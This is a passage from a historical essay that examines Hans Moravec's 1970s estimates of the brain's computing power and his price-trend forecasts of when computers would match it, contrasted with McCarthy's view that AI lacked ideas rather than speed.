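The 1976 essay contains a partial, general answer to McCarthy. Moravec argued that with more computer power, researchers could try out competing schemes that were too slow to run and use the results to find improvements. In the 1978 version, he followed the vision estimate immediately with his account of the rover, whose tests took hours and would have taken days or weeks with better methods. He did not mention McCarthy, but the passage works as a reply because it shifts the question from whether a slow machine can run a good vision program to how researchers could find such a program using a slow machine.

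McCarthy's own figures show that a slow machine is good enough to prove that a known method works but very poorly suited to finding an unknown one. If a brute-force method takes nine hours per picture on a KL-10 and a test needs twenty pictures, in line with Moravec's experience, each test takes about a week. Trying a hundred variations takes about two years, even with nobody else using the computer. On a machine a thousand times faster, each test takes about eleven minutes and the hundred variations take less than a day.

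A faster computer helps more with some kinds of search than with others. In the same essay, Moravec observed that the number of possibilities to examine when looking for the best assembly of components usually grows exponentially with the number of components. A million is roughly 2^20, so in a blind search, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more yes-or-no design choices in the same time. Moravec proposed building in stages and getting each part working before combining them. Speed then helps a great deal, if the researcher has candidates worth testing at each stage.

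The rover's history has examples of both needs. An earlier and simpler program, which steered the vehicle along a road by tracking points on the horizon, took at most 15 seconds a step on the KA-10 and worked well when the radio link was working. Moravec then tried to make the vehicle avoid obstacles by tracking points with a single fixed camera as it rolled forward. The program miscalculated the vehicle's movement in 10 to 20 per cent of steps, which was far too often for a trip of tens of steps, and running it faster would not have corrected these errors.

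The solution came from lizards that Moravec kept in a terrarium. Before pouncing on a fly, a lizard would fix one eye on it and sway its head slowly from side to side. Moravec put the camera on a sliding mount so that it could also move from side to side. At each stop, the camera took nine pictures exactly 6.5 centimetres apart, and the program combined distance measurements from all 36 possible pairs.

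More computing power would not have produced this idea. But the idea relied on collecting far more information than was strictly necessary, so it needed more computing. A faster machine might also have made the fixed camera workable, by letting Moravec take pictures at much shorter intervals than his computer's speed allowed.

The slow machine allowed little experimenting in the final tests. Moravec had been developing the program since 1974, but the complete system was ready only two weeks before the laboratory moved out of its building in 1979. An interesting obstacle course took three to five hours, and the batteries for the video system lasted five at most. The KL-10 was free enough only on some nights between two and six in the morning and on some weekend mornings. Moravec spent the first week removing trivial bugs. In the second, he completed three full runs and had two false starts.

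Afterwards he found some modest changes that would have solved most of the problems in those runs. The program had correctly located a few points on each obstacle it hit, for instance, and then thrown them out in a later check. Another fix removed almost all the errors in the vehicle's estimate of its position when he fed the program the stored pictures from the outdoor run. With runs of ten minutes instead of five hours, he would very likely have found these faults while he could still do something about them. (He never tried the corrected program on the vehicle, but this was because the new building was too cramped.)

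Stored pictures were enough to find and test the position fix, which fits McCarthy's argument. Besides slow computing, a broken television transmitter had also held the project up, earlier delaying Moravec by nine months. A commercial replacement cost $4,000, ten times what the laboratory had ever spent on the vehicle's hardware, and McCarthy agreed to buy one only after Moravec showed he could do computer vision. Moravec wrote the demonstration program in a month.

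The rover is good evidence that more speed would have helped, but it does not support a figure of a hundred thousand or a million. The program spent about a third of its running time getting usable pictures out of a poor digitizer, the device that turned the television signal into numbers. Moravec thought that the program might run five times faster with a modern digitizer, a special processor for arithmetic on whole arrays of numbers, more memory and tidier code, and that this would give him "considerable breathing room" for new experiments.

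## The estimate from switching neurons

In his second estimate, Moravec treated both brains and computers as systems that change from one state to another, and compared how many different states each could reach in a given time. He did not base this comparison on vision or any other particular task.

### Compute power and compute energy

Moravec started from the idea that something that computes a great deal changes state in complicated and unexpected ways. A stationary rock does very little computing because anyone can predict what it will do next. Information theory already had a measure of unpredictability, and he borrowed it. If a system can move to any of N next states, and p_i is the probability of the i-th, the information in the change is

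CE = −Σ p_i log2 p_i bits.

He called this quantity compute energy. To get compute power, he divided each term by t_i, the time that change takes:

CP = −Σ (p_i log2 p_i) / t_i bits per second.

If all the changes are equally likely and take the same time t, the formulas reduce to CE = log2 N and CP = log2 N / t.

If a device moves to one of eight equally likely states every half second, each change carries 3 bits and the compute power is 6 bits per second. If one state has a 90% chance of coming up and the other seven split the remaining 10% equally, each change carries only about 0.75 bits, and the compute power falls to about 1.5 bits per second. If the device steps through the eight states in a fixed order, each change carries no information and the compute power is zero.

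The names "compute energy" and "compute power" come from a comparison with batteries, which store a certain amount of energy and deliver it at a certain rate. Moravec also used "compute energy" to mean the variety of states a system could ever reach, which in a computer is roughly the size of its memory. Compute power is proportional to speed, and the compute powers of independent machines add together.

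### 27 bits a microsecond

For the KA-10, Moravec counted the choices open to a programmer at each step. In one microsecond the machine could carry out one of about 2^5 kinds of instruction, using one of 2^4 accumulators (fast registers for arithmetic) and one of 2^18 words of memory. That makes 2^27 possible next states, or 27 bits per microsecond, so the compute power is 27 million bits per second. He called this an extreme upper bound.

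One reason is that different sequences of instructions often have the same result. Loading one number into one accumulator and another number into a second has the same effect in either order. Moravec took the worst case, in which the order never matters. The machine executes a million instructions in a second, and a million different instructions can come in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million). The logarithm of that number to base 2 is about 18.5 million. Dividing the number of states means subtracting logarithms, so

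27,000,000 − 18,500,000 = 8,500,000 bits per second.

The result depends on measuring over one second. The amount to subtract is about log2 n − 1.44 bits per instruction for n instructions, so it grows as the period gets longer. The KA-10 would come out at 18.5 million bits per second if measured over a millisecond, and at 5.2 million over ten seconds. Moravec gave no reason for choosing a second, and he measured the brain over a millisecond with no correction of this kind.

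Memory sets a further limit. With 9.4 million bits to fill, the machine could run at this rate for only 1.1 seconds before it reached a state that it could have reached sooner by another route. A disk could bring in fresh information, but Moravec estimated that in practice it would add less than a million bits per second. He settled on at most 10^7 bits per second for a typical laboratory computer. (With the makers' average of 0.38 MIPS, the 8.5 million would drop to about 3.8 million.)

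He also used the measure to explain why convenient programming languages waste so much of a machine's power. Compilers and interpreters generate the same sequences of instructions again and again, which makes the machine's behaviour more predictable.

### Forty billion switches

The calculation for the brain is shorter. Forty billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, have 2^(40 × 10^9) possible patterns. If every neuron can change once a millisecond, the compute power is

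40 × 10^9 bits / 10^-3 seconds = 4 × 10^13 bits per second.

Moravec called this "about a million times the maximum power of the KA-10". Dividing it by the upper bound of 27 million gives 1.5 million, which fits his description, but dividing it by the 8.5 million he had reached after correcting that bound gives 4.7 million. The smaller ratio relies on a speed that he had just said the computer could not sustain, though at the long-run rate of growth the difference would move a forecast by only about two and a half years.

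Besides the switching time and the number of neurons, he listed two other assumptions. One was that the brain's processing power lies in its neurons and their connections, not in some denser chemical code such as nucleic acids. The other was that the neurons work reasonably efficiently.

The first assumption has held up well enough for an estimate of this kind. To support the second, Moravec pointed to the few nervous systems for which physiologists had tentative wiring diagrams, including much of the sea slug's brain and the part of the locust's nervous system that controls flight. Their neurons formed economical circuits, and he thought evolution would remove redundant cells because they use energy. This is reasonable evidence about sea slugs and locusts, but weak evidence about the human cortex. The two numerical assumptions are easier to check.

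### Sixty to a hundred billion neurons

If Moravec had used the hundred billion neurons he gave elsewhere in the same essay, his estimate would have been two and a half times higher. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) reports that published estimates ranged from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 before settling on 100 billion around 1991, with no clear study behind that figure. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, says that people believed the 100 billion figure for half a century, which fits better with Moravec's use of it in 1976.

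In 2009 a research group reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. The group broke the tissue down into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, stained a protein found in the nuclei of neurons, and counted samples. Goriely calculates that four brains can only place the average for men between 73 and 99 billion, with 95 per cent confidence. A second study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely concludes that nobody knows the number. Lent, whose group did the second study, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025) and stresses how difficult such work on human brains is, though he also recommends using the estimates cautiously.

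This dispute matters very little to a hardware-based forecast. All nine brains had more than 60 billion neurons, so Moravec's 40 billion was too low. But using 86 billion would only double his estimate and delay the predicted date by about a year and a half.

The kind of neuron may matter more. The cortex has only about 16 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports averages of 10 to 21 billion from three studies, with individuals differing by a factor of two or more. Most of the brain's other neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a 2013 paper, estimates that granule cells, one type of cerebellar neuron, make up half of all the neurons in the brain. Moravec's formula counts a granule cell, which is tiny and has about four inputs, as one switch,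 the same as a large cell in the cortex with thousands of inputs.

### How often neurons fire

The assumption about switching makes a much bigger difference. Moravec counted a full bit per neuron every millisecond, which is correct only if the neuron is equally likely to be firing or silent in each millisecond. Such a neuron would fire at random about 500 times a second.

Real neurons fire far less often on average. In the 1940s McCulloch put the average at about 20 times a second, and current estimates are lower. *Contributions of action potentials to scalp EEG*, a 2025 paper, gives an average of 0.1 to 2 firings a second for the whole brain. For the human cortex, *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain*, a 2021 review, finds that recordings typically average 0.1 to 1.4 firings a second, though some studies report 4 to 7.

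The older figures are higher partly because of how physiologists looked for neurons, as Levenstein and Okun (2022) explain in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*. An experimenter would push a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until it picked up a cell that was firing vigorously, and so recorded mostly highly active cells. Methods without this bias show that most cells fire rarely while a few fire a lot. In one set of recordings from 106 neurons, 14 fired less than once every hundred seconds.

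A neuron that fires once a second is easy to predict. Someone who guesses "not firing" every millisecond will be right 999 times out of 1,000. Moravec did not calculate what such a neuron contributes, but his own formula, with a probability of 0.001, gives

−0.001 log2 0.001 − 0.999 log2 0.999 = 0.0114 bits per millisecond,

or about 11 bits per second instead of 1,000. The estimate for the whole brain falls nearly ninetyfold, which at the long-run rate would bring a forecast forward by almost ten years. The same calculation at other firing rates, keeping his forty billion neurons, gives these results:

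| Average firings per second | Bits per second, one neuron | Bits per second, brain | Gap from a KA-10 at 27 million | Gap from a KA-10 at 8.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 6 × 10^10 | 2,200 | 6,900 |
| 1 | 11 | 4.6 × 10^11 | 17,000 | 54,000 |
| 20 (McCulloch) | 141 | 5.7 × 10^12 | 210,000 | 670,000 |
| 500 (implied by Moravec) | 1,000 | 4 × 10^13 | 1.5 million | 4.7 million |

These are still upper bounds, since they assume that each neuron fires independently of the others and that all have the same average rate. If a tenth of the neurons fired ten times a second and the rest were silent, the average would still be one firing a second, but each neuron would contribute only 8 bits per second on average. More precise timing would raise the estimate a little. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, credits a neuron with up to a thousand "finely timed" pulses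 per second. If other cells could detect a pulse's arrival to within a tenth of a millisecond, a neuron firing once a second would contribute about 15 bits per second instead of 11.

Moravec could fairly reply that he was estimating what neurons are able to do. He wrote that there was "no particular reason" why every neuron should not be able to change state every millisecond. Some neurons do reach 500 firings a second or more, but they can't all do so, because firing uses energy. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* cites an analysis of the energy available to the primate neocortex, the outer layer that makes up most of the cortex, which put the sustainable average at 0.16 firings per second for each neuron. A rate of 500 is about three thousand times that. Moravec had argued that evolution removes whatever wastes energy, and infrequent firing saves energy. It also conveys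 more information per pulse, which by his formula is 11 bits for a neuron firing once a second and 2 bits for one firing 500 times a second.

The KA-10 does not run at its maximum either. Using a high-level language and an interpreter reduces its speed to about 10^6 or 10^5 bits per second. If the brain's neurons fire once a second, the ratio of brain to machine is then between half a million and five million. Measuring both in ordinary use therefore gives roughly the famous factor of a million, but only because two large corrections happen to cancel.

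### Rewiring the KA-10

Moravec warned that much of the gap came from how he had counted. He considered every way the brain's neurons could be connected, which he described as the search space open to evolution, but for the KA-10 he considered only every program it could run without rewiring. Evolution could change the brain's circuits, while the programmer had to work through an instruction set that used only a small part of the machine at each step.

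If someone could rewire the computer for each new task, its 100,000 devices would supply 10^12 bits per second. Moravec's figure for the brain is only 40 times higher. The computer's rate is twice the figure for a brain whose neurons fire once a second, although the devices in any real computer would also be idle much of the time. Moravec added that his calculations might be "overly pessimistic" if automatic design and manufacture made small batches of special-purpose chips cheap.

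Rewiring the processor would not add memory, so the KA-10 would still hold 9.4 million bits. The brain's 40 billion is more than four thousand times as much. At 10^12 bits per second, the rewired machine would process the entire contents of its memory in about nine microseconds.

Even 40 billion bits can't be right for the brain. In Moravec's calculation, the brain's state consists only of which neurons are firing, and the whole pattern can change every millisecond. A brain like that would remember nothing for longer than a millisecond unless it kept repeating the pattern. Lasting memories must be stored elsewhere, mainly in the strength of the synapses, which later estimates try to count.

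### Reachable states and useful work

Suppose a television set with no signal shows 200,000 dots that turn light or dark at random thirty times a second. By the formula, its compute power is 6 million bits per second, not far below the corrected figure for the KA-10, though it computes nothing. The same formula gives zero for a computer working out the digits of pi, because anyone who knows the program and is prepared to repeat the work can predict everything the computer will do.

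Moravec saw part of this problem. He gave the example of a display that flashes 1, 2, 3, 4 at fixed intervals, which is predictable to an adult but might be informative to a young child. He concluded that the amount of computing a device does is "in the mind of the beholder". He avoided the difficulty by measuring what a programmer could make the machine do next, instead of what it does when running a given program.

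This makes more sense, but it doesn't measure work. One second of freely chosen instructions, at 27 bits each, would require a program of 27 million bits, nearly three times what the KA-10's memory could hold. Any real program that runs for more than a moment therefore repeats instructions, and it often does its useful work by repeating them. The measure also leaves out what an instruction achieves. Multiplying two long numbers counts the same as copying one number. Doubling the memory adds a bit to every instruction without making anything run faster.

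Another problem is that the total compute power of a group of machines is the same whether or not they can exchange messages. On the chart in the 1978 version, Moravec gave a pocket calculator about 1,000 bits per second, the same as one neuron, so forty billion unconnected calculators would match a human brain by this measure. He knew that such a collection would be no use, and in both versions he designed a network to connect many small computers.

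The chart also puts the KA-10 between a slug, at about a million bits per second, and a bee, at about a billion. It is hard to say whether that is right. The KA-10 could do algebra, which no bee can do, but Moravec was having great difficulty getting a KA-10 to steer a vehicle around obstacles. The chart ranks the sperm whale above humans because its brain is larger. Moravec accepted this, having suggested that humans are perhaps not individually the most intelligent animals on the planet. McCarthy thought they probably are, though his comments did not mention compute power or the forty billion neurons.

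*Wilson–Cowan Equations for Neocortical Dynamics*, a 2016 review, uses the same arithmetic as Moravec for a different purpose. It assumes 50 billion two-state neurons in the cortex, well above the counts just given, and calculates that they have about 10^(1.5 × 10^10) possible configurations. The review argues from the size of this number that the cortex must be treated statistically. It calls the two-state neuron the simplest possible model of what is "actually a complex switching device".

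Estimates of the brain's power in bits per second can also count very different things. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a 2019 paper, quotes an estimate of 5.5 × 10^16, over a thousand times Moravec's total, though it is also based on the pulses that neurons send. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is about 640,000 bits per second each, far more than a switch that changes once a millisecond could supply.

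Compute power limits what a machine can do. A machine that can reach only a few states cannot produce varied behaviour, however good its program is. The KA-10's low score is therefore some evidence that it could not match a brain on tasks that need many different responses quickly. A high score shows only that a machine might do well on such tasks if it is well designed.

### Energy per bit

Moravec also compared the energy that neurons and electronics use. Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to make one bit stand out from the random motion of heat. He took it as Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, about 4 × 10^-21 joules at the temperature of the body. (In 1978 he multiplied this by 0.69 to correct it, which lowered every efficiency by the same proportion.) Dividing the minimum by the energy that a device actually uses gives its efficiency. His inputs, without his rounding,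 lead to these figures:

| | Bits per second | Power | Energy per bit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 4 × 10^13 | 40 watts | 10^-12 joules | 4 × 10^-9 |
| KA-10 | 8.5 × 10^6 | 10 kilowatts | 10^-3 joules | 3.5 × 10^-18 |
| One TTL gate | 10^8 | 1 milliwatt | 10^-11 joules | 4 × 10^-10 |
| One Josephson junction gate, at 4 degrees above absolute zero | 10^11 | 10^-7 watts | 10^-18 joules | 5.5 × 10^-5 |

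A logic gate is a small circuit that combines a few signals into one, and TTL was the most common kind in the 1970s. The KA-10 uses about a billion times as much energy per bit as the brain, but a single TTL gate uses only ten times as much. Moravec wrote that the gate was a hundred times worse, because he had rounded the brain's efficiency up to 10^-8 and the gate's down to 10^-10. His figure may still be right, since standard TTL gates used closer to ten milliwatts than one. Integrated injection logic, a newer kind of circuit, was a hundred times as efficient as TTL, and he thought this made it about as efficient as neurons.

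The figures for the brain need adjusting too. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives the brain's power consumption as 15 to 25 watts. At 20 watts, with 86 billion neurons firing once a second, the brain uses about 2 × 10^-11 joules per bit, and the TTL gate looks about as efficient as a neuron. Josephson junctions, experimental superconducting switches, used far less energy per bit than either. A refrigerator to keep them cold would use a hundred times as much energy as the switches themselves, but even with that included, they would need much less energy per bit than the brain.

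Moravec inferred from this that engineers could probably build the equivalent of a human nervous system from types of gate they already knew how to make. He suggested a million gates of integrated injection logic, or ten thousand Josephson gates, together with a trillion bits of slower storage. At full speed, either design would use no more power than a brain.

He can't have meant a neuron-by-neuron copy. A trillion bits shared among forty billion neurons is 25 bits each, but it takes 36 bits to specify which neuron a single connection leads to. Each of the million gates would also have to update forty thousand neurons every millisecond, so the storage could not be slow. The machine would have to produce the same behaviour with a more compact design, which nobody had. The energy comparison shows that heat and electricity need not prevent such a machine, but it doesn't help with the design.

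Moravec did not expect anyone to produce such a design within the next few years. He thought the problem would be easier if the designers could work with large ready-made parts, and that the best such parts yet discovered were the statements of a good high-level programming language. He called these "probably the quickest route to human equivalence", provided they gave access to enough raw power.

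## From the price of transistors to a date

To estimate when computers would close the millionfold gap, Moravec needed to know how fast the price of computing was falling and how much a laboratory could spend.

### Transistor prices from 1950 to 1976

In the essay of May 1976, Moravec drew a price curve out of typed characters, one row to a year, and wrote some of the prices beside it. The transistor prices are these (the one for 1970 comes from the curve itself):

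| Year | Price of a transistor | Change since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | $100 | |
| 1957 | $10 | 10 times cheaper in 6 years |
| 1960 | $1 | 10 times cheaper in 3 years |
| 1965 | 8 cents | 12.5 times cheaper in 5 years |
| 1970 | 1 cent | 8 times cheaper in 5 years |
| 1976 | 0.05 cents, in a $5 calculator | 20 times cheaper in 6 years |

Over the 25 years, the price fell by a factor of 200,000, or a factor of ten every 4.7 years. Moravec rounded this to a "steady factor of ten every five years". At that rate, the amount a dollar buys doubles about every eighteen months.

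He also listed prices for finished products. A small computer cost $100,000 in 1962 (the IBM 1620), $10,000 in 1968 (the PDP-8) and $1,000 in 1974 (a PDP-11), so the price fell tenfold every six years rather than every five. These were three different machines, which makes the comparison rough, but a slower fall is plausible because a computer also needs circuit boards, wiring and a power supply.

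On the other hand, Moravec said that his trend held "if speed and reliability gains are included", yet the transistor prices in the table fall at that rate even without counting speed. Transistors were also getting faster, so the price of computing should have fallen faster than the price of transistors. The two corrections work in opposite directions, so a factor of ten every five years seems a fair summary of the data he had.

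### A thousandfold fall in ten years

Moravec expected prices to fall faster than the trend over the next few years. In his view, prices dropped more steeply whenever a product became cheap enough for a mass market, because of competition and large production runs. This had happened with transistor radios in the early 1960s and was happening with pocket calculators and digital watches. He expected microcomputers to be next, as manufacturers put them into stoves, washing machines, sewing machines and soon cars. He wrote that prices could fall by a factor of 100 in five years during such periods. He forecast a fall of that size for the first five years and the usual factor of ten for the five after that.

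Moravec's own chart shows no hundredfold fall in price in five years. The steepest fall, from the late 1950s to the early 1960s, is about fiftyfold, though the graph is made of typed characters and can only be read roughly. The price of four-function calculators fell fortyfold in six years, from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976. Moravec argued that cheap processors would fall in price even faster than radios or calculators because they had more uses. That is a reason to expect a steep fall, but not specifically a hundredfold one. He also listed coming technologies, such as denser memory chips and the use of electron beams and X-rays to make smaller circuits, which supported his belief that prices would keep falling but did not establish a rate.

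For the price of computing in 1976, he took the LSI-11, a small 16-bit computer that sold for under $500 in large quantities. Another $500 would buy 32K of extra memory. (His own figure of 0.1 cents per bit gives $524 for that many 16-bit words.) He judged the resulting $1,000 machine to be "somewhat less powerful than the KA-10", and the rest of the calculation is short:

- A million such machines would match a human nervous system.
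- In 1976 a million dollars bought a thousand of them, a thousand times too few.
- In ten years the price would fall by a factor of 100 × 10 = 1,000, so the same computing power would cost $1 instead of $1,000.
- In 1986, therefore, a million dollars would buy human equivalence.

"Ten years" is the waiting time for a buyer with a million dollars, and it depends as much on that budget as on the price trend. The budget covers a factor of a thousand, and falling prices cover the other thousand. By the same reasoning, a buyer with a billion dollars could have bought a million machines immediately, while a buyer with a thousand dollars would have had to wait thirty years, at the steady rate, for prices to fall a millionfold.

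The calculation covers only processors and memory. If cabinets, power supplies, disks and the connections between machines triple the cost, human equivalence at a million dollars comes about two and a half years later at the steady rate. Each machine has only a sixteenth of the KA-10's memory. Matching it would cost about $9,400 per machine at 0.1 cents a bit, which would make the system roughly ten times as expensive and delay human equivalence at a million dollars by five years. But the extra memory may be unnecessary, because a million of the smaller memories would together hold 6 × 10^11 bits, more than half of the trillion bits that Moravec allowed for a machine equivalent to a brain.

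### Slower trends and bigger brains

The table below repeats the calculation with other price trends and with estimates of the brain's computing power a hundred times lower and higher than Moravec's. Errors of that size are realistic, since accounting for how rarely neurons fire, for instance, lowers his estimate nearly a hundredfold, and counting synapses could raise it by more than that. The budget is a million dollars in every case.

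| Price trend | Brain needs 100 times less | Moravec's estimate | Brain needs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's forecast (100-fold by 1981, then tenfold every five years) | 1978 | 1986 | 1996 |
| Tenfold every five years | 1981 | 1991 | 2001 |
| Tenfold every six years, like his small computers | 1982 | 1994 | 2006 |
| Twofold every two years | 1983 | 1996 | 2009 |

At the steady rate, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only ten years, and a seemingly modest error in the trend can move it just as far. Someone who accepts Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power but expects computing to halve in price every two years gets 1996 instead of 1986.

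An error in the rate also shifts the date more when the gap is larger, because halving the rate (in orders of magnitude per year) doubles the wait. The fastest and slowest trends give dates five years apart for the smallest brain in the table and thirteen years apart for the largest.

Moravec expected prices to collapse, which brought his date forward by five years compared with the steady trend. Even on the steady trend, his data implied that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in 1991, well within the careers of the people he was trying to persuade.

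### Connecting the processors

The most general way to connect many computers is a crossbar, a grid with a switch for each pair of sender and receiver. It needs n² switches for n computers, or about a million for a thousand. Moravec considered it economical only up to about a hundred computers. He adapted a cheaper design that K. E. Batcher had published in 1968, which delivers messages by sorting them.

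Batcher's building block is a circuit that sorts two numbers. The numbers arrive one bit at a time, starting with the most significant, and the circuit passes both through while their bits match. At the first difference, it connects the number with the 0 to the output for the smaller number and the other to the output for the larger, and it keeps those connections for the remaining bits. Several of these circuits form a merger, which combines two ordered lists into one ordered list. A cascade of mergers forms ordered pairs, then ordered groups of four, eight and so on, until the whole list is in order.

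If every computer has a number as its address, sorting can also route messages. Moravec (1978), in *Fully Interconnecting Multiple Computers with Pipelined Sorting Nets*, set out the procedure:

1. Every computer sends a message that begins with the destination's address and a priority number. A sorting network groups the messages by destination, with the most urgent at the head of each group.
2. A merger adds one blank message for each destination, which lands directly in front of the most urgent message for that destination.
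3. A row of circuits compares neighbouring messages. Where a blank comes just before a real message for the same destination, the circuits swap their contents.
4. Another sorting network restores the original order. The blanks, some of which now carry messages, come out at the destinations, and everything else goes back to the senders.

Suppose computers 3 and 7 both send a message to computer 5, and computer 3's message is more urgent. Computer 5 receives the urgent message. Computer 3 gets a blank back, which confirms delivery, while computer 7 gets its own message back and can try again.

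In Batcher's version, the messages returned through the network they had come by, which could not accept new ones in the meantime. Moravec added a separate network for the return, so a new set of messages could follow directly behind the last. This took a little over twice as many sorting circuits, though simpler ones.

The cost per computer rises roughly as the square of the logarithm of the number of computers, which is slow:

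| | 1,024 computers | About a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-number sorting circuits per computer | 105 | 357 |
| Chips per computer, with 48 pins each | 4.1 | 12.75 |
| Crossbar switches per computer, for comparison | 1,024 | About a million |
| Time to deliver a message at 100 million bits per second | 2 microseconds | 6 microseconds |

Moravec expected a network for about a thousand computers to cost about as much as the computers themselves. That doubles the price of the system and, at the steady rate, adds a year and a half, which he did not include in his ten-year calculation.

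He also claimed in *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) that the network would cost no more than the processors, even in a system of a million. This is hard to believe of the machines he forecast. If each computer costs a dollar and needs almost 13 chips to connect it, each chip has to cost less than eight cents, including its 48 pins and the wiring. Moravec conceded that the biggest systems would probably need denser packaging, but he did not think anyone would have to build such a system within the decade. A thousand processors would do, if each was big and fast enough. Each could then cost $1,000 and would need only about four connecting chips.

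But the switch to fast processors undermines the price calculation. To supply the power of a million KA-10s, each of the thousand processors would have to be a thousand times as powerful as a KA-10. The largest scientific computers on sale in the 1970s were about a hundred times as powerful as a KA-10 and cost around $10 million, so Moravec needed processors ten times as powerful for a ten-thousandth of the price. He had based his price on slow machines like the LSI-11, in which a KA-10's worth of computing cost about $1,000, but in the fastest machines it cost about $100,000. Cheaper transistors make a small computer cheaper without much further effort, but to make one processor a thousand times faster, engineers also have to speed up the transistors or keep many more of them busy at once.

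Faster processors would also spend more of their time waiting. A KA-10 executes about two instructions while a message crosses the network, and a processor a thousand times faster executes about two thousand. Moravec's sketch of a parallel Lisp made use of such waits. A processor evaluating a function of three arguments would hand each argument to another processor and switch to a different job until the answers came back. He called the software outlines "only partly baked" and recommended building a moderate-sized system, because an ordinary computer would be far too slow to simulate one.

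### From ten years to the end of the century

In the 1976 essay, Moravec concluded that in ten years a million dollars would put human equivalence in hardware "within reach", but he did not say when anyone would have the programs. *Intelligent Machines*, which combines that essay with a less technical one, forecasts that in ten years machines will think as well as people, if his hardware projections are correct and software keeps pace. The 1978 version of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* repeats this forecast in the same words.

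Both versions put the date ten years away in the same words, so it moved from 1986 in the 1976 version to 1988 in the 1978 version. The price of the LSI-11 also stayed at $1,000, though it would have fallen to about $160 by 1978 if computing had been getting a hundred times cheaper every five years. Moravec clearly had not redone the calculation, but he may just have left an old passage alone, so this doesn't show that the forecast was already failing.

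Both later texts also predict that human equivalence would come "into the pocket calculator price range" after another 15 years, soon after 2000. At the steady rate, the price would fall in those 15 years from a million dollars to a thousand, the price of a four-function calculator in 1966. Reaching the $5 price of a 1976 calculator would take another 11 or 12 years. Moravec expected cheap robot labour and better engineering to keep prices falling. Either he was counting on these to speed up the fall, or he was thinking of an expensive pocket calculator.

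Moravec gave different dates in another essay from the same period, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978). An archive of his work files it under 1981, but it has a 1978 copyright and covers a chess match played that August. He now expected enough computer power for human equivalence to be available "at great cost in a decade" and cheaply by the end of the century.

This time Moravec started from the largest scientific computers. Ten thousand of them, each with a hundred times the power of a PDP-10, would match a brain for $100 billion, "an offer easily refused". He no longer assumed that prices would collapse and used the steady rate of decline, which makes computing 10,000 times cheaper in twenty years. At that rate, the cost would fall to $1 billion after ten years, which fits his phrase "at great cost", and to $10 million by about 1998.

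For a machine costing a million dollars, as in the original forecast, the new figures give 2003. That is 17 years later than the date in the first essay, written about two years earlier, although the brain estimate was the same. Ten of those years come from starting with large computers instead of the LSI-11, which made computing a hundred times more expensive in the calculation. Five come from dropping the price collapse, and two from the later starting date.

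Even the steady rate was optimistic for large computers, judging by the same essay. Moravec remarked that the PDP-10 was a decade old and that machines at a similar price had become ten times as fast. The steady rate assumed that gain would take only five years. If the slower growth had continued, the $10 million machine would not have arrived until about 2018.

He also made a more hopeful forecast. Circuits wired for particular tasks could be about a thousand times as powerful as the same components in a general-purpose computer, and design was becoming more automatic. He thought these developments and the general fall in prices should bring the price of a human-equivalent machine down to a year's salary within twenty years. He did not show the calculation, but dividing $10 million by a thousand gives $10,000, roughly a year's salary in 1978.

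Moravec also stopped assuming that software would keep pace. He acknowledged that people disagreed about how long the right programs would take to write, and he estimated the time separately, by analogy with evolution. About 300 million years separated the first neurons from worms, and similar intervals separated worms from simple vertebrates and simple vertebrates from humans. Technology had produced electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and, he reckoned, "semi-intelligent machines by 1980". Adding another thirty years, he arrived at truly smart machines by 2010.

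This is weak evidence for a date. The thirty-year intervals depend on which inventions one chooses, the 1980 milestone was still two years away, and there is no reason to expect engineering to go through the same stages as evolution in the same proportions. But the essay at least gives separate dates for the hardware and the intelligence, about twelve years apart, whereas the earlier texts gave one date for both.

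### The plan as Moravec remembered it

In his 2004 account of how his predictions had changed, Moravec described the original forecast differently. He remembered estimating the brain at 10^12 operations per second, first writing this up in 1974, and proposing to connect a million single-chip computers. He had thought this would take about ten years and cost a few billion dollars with "an Apollo scale effort".

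Much of this agrees with the 1976 essay. A million machines each running a million instructions per second do make 10^12 operations per second, and the ten years and the price trend are the same. But in 1976 he proposed waiting until a million dollars was enough, and he mentioned neither billions nor an Apollo programme. His only reference to spaceflight was a remark that Robert Goddard and Wernher von Braun had built rockets instead of first looking for universal laws of rocket construction.

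He may have been remembering an earlier plan. People at the Stanford laboratory were discussing Batcher's network for such a machine by January 1975, so a 1974 proposal is quite possible. A few billion dollars is also about right for a million small computers, which at $1,000 each would have cost one billion, or two with the network. In that plan, the ten years would have been for building the machine, not for waiting until it became affordable. But not all the details in the 2004 account are reliable. In it, the $5 calculator is on sale by 1974, while the chart in the 1976 essay has it in 1976. And a few billion dollars was not really Apollo scale by Moravec's own figures, since *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* had put the cost of Apollo at forty billion.

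His memory of the late 1970s fits the documents better. He recalled that by then he no longer expected an Apollo programme for artificial intelligence, but thought an effort like that of the weapons laboratories could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. That matches the $10 million machine of about 1998.

The discrepancy affects how to judge the ten-year forecast. If the forecast depended on a national programme that never happened, as in the 2004 account, it was never tested. In the 1976 essay, it depended only on the price of electronics and a budget of a million dollars, so anyone can check it against what a million dollars bought in 1986.

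## Was AI short of speed or of ideas?

If prices had fallen as Moravec expected, a laboratory with a million dollars could have bought as much computing power as a brain has in 1986 without knowing how to program it. Moravec thought the programs would come fairly quickly once researchers had enough power. McCarthy thought the field was short of ideas, although he accepted that faster machines might help people find them.

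### Octopuses and aeroplanes

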